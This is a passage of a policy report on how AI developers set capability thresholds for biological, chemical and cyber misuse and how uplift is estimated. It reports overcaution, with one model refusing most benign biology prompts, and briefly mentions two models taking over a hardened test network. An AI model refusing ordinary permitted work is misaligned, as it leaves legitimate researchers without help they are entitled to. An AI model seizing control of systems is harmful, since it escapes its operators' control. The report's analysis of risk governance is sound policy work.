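| DeepMind: CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and a recommended security level |
| DeepMind: cyber | None named | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and a recommended security level |

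Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. In April 2026, it added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, an internal body must approve the safety case before broad release.

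Anthropic defines CB-2 in the most detail. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and Anthropic measures the model's effect against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly measures its High threshold in biology against the tools of 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, small improvements from one model to the next still count towards the total.

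Companies and the law set different thresholds for a catastrophe. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. COVID-19 caused more than seven million reported deaths, about 140,000 times California's casualty threshold. A model could therefore stay far below CB-2 and still create a risk that the law requires Anthropic to address. Anthropic covers the legal definitions in separate documents.

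Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the company tests and restricts its models' hacking ability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company will keep its current level of protection for chemical and biological risks whatever its competitors do. At CB-2, Anthropic also recommends that developers make their models hard to steal, even for well-resourced attackers. This would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most OC4 operations, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

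### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to consider the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse a model. When they test a model, they should try to draw out as much of its capability as realistic attackers could. They also have to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop.

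NIST's draft AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute guideline behind the threat profiles described earlier, is also voluntary and recommends that developers consider attackers' motives and resources.

Neither document specifies how much uplift is too much. The Code's definition of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the Code and California's law, and the framework repeats the Code's wording without adding a number. Two companies could therefore follow the Code carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

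### Anthropic's decisions in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 judgement changed little, because Anthropic had already put Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 in June. The main question was whether Opus 5.5 reached CB-2. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

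This argument depends on the earlier judgement being sound. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 with some uncertainty, and had called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. A series of models can also cross a threshold unnoticed if each is compared only with the one before. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale and the first model scores 70. If each new model scores 10 percent higher than the last, the next four score 77, 85, 93 and 102. The last of these crosses the threshold with the same 10 percent improvement as the others.

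For Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic had newer evidence from people using the model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

| Measure | Result |
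|---|---|
| Best feasibility score of any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2 | 15 working days |
| The same estimate for Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |

People with Mythos 5.2 worked about 7.5 times as fast as they could have without it, assuming an eight-hour working day. The figure for Opus 5.5 would be 4.2 if its users also had 16 hours. The estimated speedup therefore grew by almost 80 percent in seven weeks, but the plans remained poor. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

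The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model did not replace a top specialist, since even a team of bacteriophage experts scored no higher than 3. The speed-up matters less for CB-2, which is about whether a team still needs the specialist. It would matter a great deal in an estimate of expected harm, because a faster team can try more designs. The exercise could understate the risk, because teams had trouble with the software around the model and a real weapons programme would have months to fix such problems.

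Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he objects to the method, which he describes as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this kind of testing will detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it said it had not fixed the tests beforehand because predefined tests can miss new risks or be far too cautious, and the most accurate tests change often. That is a fair argument against tying a decision permanently to one test. But before each exercise, Anthropic could still publish the result that would change its mind. For example, it might say that it will presume CB-2 if a quarter of the teams score at least 7 for feasibility, and that it will explain why if it later decides otherwise.

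Anthropic released the same model under two names, with access depending on the user. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause even when no model has crossed a threshold.

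### How much help is "significant"?

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critic pointed out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat, or all of them. If 1,000 novices tried each year, there would be one success a decade under the first reading and 1,000 a year under the second.

"Significantly help" in CB-1 has the same problem. CB-2 is clearer because an outsider could at least ask whether a team still needed the specialist, but it doesn't specify how often the team must succeed. DeepMind's wording refers directly to expected harm, which is closer to what an estimator calculates, but it doesn't specify how much additional expected harm is too much.

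Companies have a reasonable excuse for avoiding numerical limits, because small trials are so imprecise that the decision could depend on luck. A rule can allow for this by applying the limit to the top of the confidence interval instead of the best guess. In the large laboratory trial of mid-2025, the top of the interval was 2.62 times the success rate without AI. A company whose limit was a fivefold increase could have ruled out an increase that large for the novices and models tested, but one whose limit was a doubling could not.

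Anthropic once used a fivefold uplift as the threshold in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The measured uplift was about half that, but the company still added stronger safeguards.

### When a developer can't rule a capability out

The *System card* for Opus 4 explains that Anthropic made that decision in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out dangerous uplift. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* calls this a precaution. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol.

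This reverses the burden of proof, which is sensible when safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $20 million a year in staff and lost business. If the model has the dangerous capability, releasing it without them would cause $1 billion of expected harm, nearly all of which they would prevent. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model has the capability is above about 2 percent. A developer who thinks the chance is 10 percent should add them, even though the model probably lacks the capability.

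That calculation should include the burden on legitimate users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the benign prompts in October and about 57 percent by early November. Biologists who get refusals on ordinary questions may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and so may attackers.

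Precaution also makes the classification less informative. "We can't rule it out" might mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and once a company puts every new model above a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. An estimator who reads a precautionary High rating as a measured ability will overstate the uplift. Developers could prevent this by publishing their probability that the model has the capability. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, saying that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

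OpenAI's cyber decision looks right in hindsight, because two Astra models later took over AISI's hardened test network. If OpenAI had waited for proof that strong, it would have introduced its stricter protections later.

### Harm through a tier that the threshold doesn't cover

CB-1 covers people with basic training making known weapons, and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams making new ones. Neither covers a well-resourced team that uses a model to produce a known weapon faster.

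Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Until May 2026, the threshold described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but the change seems larger than that. A model that saves an expert team a year of work could meet the old description, but it doesn't meet the new one if the team still needs a world-leading specialist.

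The known cases of suspicious use also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) says that some of them belonged to state-backed groups. These cases are a good reason to estimate uplift for experts as well as novices. But five cases are too few to establish which tier poses more risk, and scientists may be overrepresented because their questions may be easier to recognise as dangerous than a novice's.

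*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already adds protections in that range, so the proposal would mostly make existing practice more predictable. It would also record progress that the current thresholds miss, such as the jump from 8.4 to 15 working days. But more levels would bring more borderline decisions, and the levels would help only if each one led to a specific action.

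OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly avoid the problem because they are based on what the model can do and don't specify an attacker. This suits a model that can carry out a whole attack alone. But the classification doesn't cover who would use the ability or how often, so OpenAI needs a separate estimate to decide who should get access.

### Capability limits and risk limits

All these rules are capability thresholds, or close to them. The alternative is a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability or amount of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and gives an example of a risk threshold: a model must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

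They consider risk thresholds more principled because society cares about the harm itself. A risk threshold also accounts for everything that changes the harm, including safeguards, the number of attackers and how the company releases the model. A model with public weights and the same model behind strict vetting have the same capabilities but very different risks. A limit set in deaths or dollars also lets a regulator compare AI with other dangers, such as nuclear power.

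The case for capability thresholds is that a company can test them before release. Risk estimates are much less reliable. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, 90 percent of the results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. If the limit were $500 million, the most likely value of $103 million would pass easily, but the top of the range would be more than three times the limit. A company that wanted to release the model could choose whichever figure passed, so whoever sets a risk threshold has to specify in advance which part of the range counts.

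Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The two-tier example shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most $10 million of harm a year. Novices make 50,000 attempts against victims worth $50,000, so each percentage point of uplift for them adds $25 million. Skilled groups make 10,000 attempts against victims worth $200,000, so each point adds $20 million. The capability threshold is then:

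> 25 × (novices' uplift in points) + 20 × (skilled groups' uplift in points) ≤ 10

The model in that example gave novices 0.2 points and skilled groups 0.5, for a total of $15 million, so it fails. If the company had looked only at novices, it would have counted $5 million and released the model. The formula also shows what a safeguard has to achieve. Halving the uplift for both tiers would cut the total to $7.5 million.

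This seems the best use of risk estimates for now, as long as someone recalculates the capability threshold when the number of attackers or the value of their victims changes. Otherwise, the threshold can become far too loose. If novices made four times as many attempts, the same 0.2 points alone would add $20 million.

Anthropic already combines the two approaches to some extent. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide. The policy sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so the report constrains the decision mainly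 by exposing the reasoning to criticism.

### What a usable estimate should state

Anyone who bases a release decision on an estimate needs to know what the estimate covers and what could make it wrong. The entries below continue the invented example of skilled criminal groups with different levels of model access.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | 500 skilled criminal groups, each making 20 attempts a year against victims worth $200,000 |
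| Access | 45 percent use downloadable models, 30 percent safeguarded public models and 15 percent stolen or resold verified accounts; 10 percent have no useful model |
| Baseline | No useful AI: 5 percent of attempts succeed, for $100 million of harm a year |
| Range | $18 million of added harm a year, with a 90 percent range from $3 million to $70 million |
| Assumptions | Defences, the number of attempts and the choice of victims stay the same |
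| Expiry date | May 31, 2027, or earlier if an open-weight model matches today's best closed models |

The actor entry should describe skill, money and numbers, not only give a label. A developer that wants to know what its own model adds should give a second baseline in which attackers have the models already available. The most useful addition to the assumptions is how much the answer would change if each one were wrong. In this example, if AI also raised the number of attempts by half, the added harm would be $77 million instead of $18 million, above the top of the stated range.

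The expiry date is the item most often missing. For cyberattacks, six months is a reasonable maximum because open models catch up quickly. An estimate can expire even if no new model appears, because developers adjust safeguards after release. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models it followed from early October to early November 2026 changed little, but one began answering more benign prompts within weeks. A developer should repeat its safeguard tests after every major change to its filters, and withdraw the old estimate if the results no longer match.
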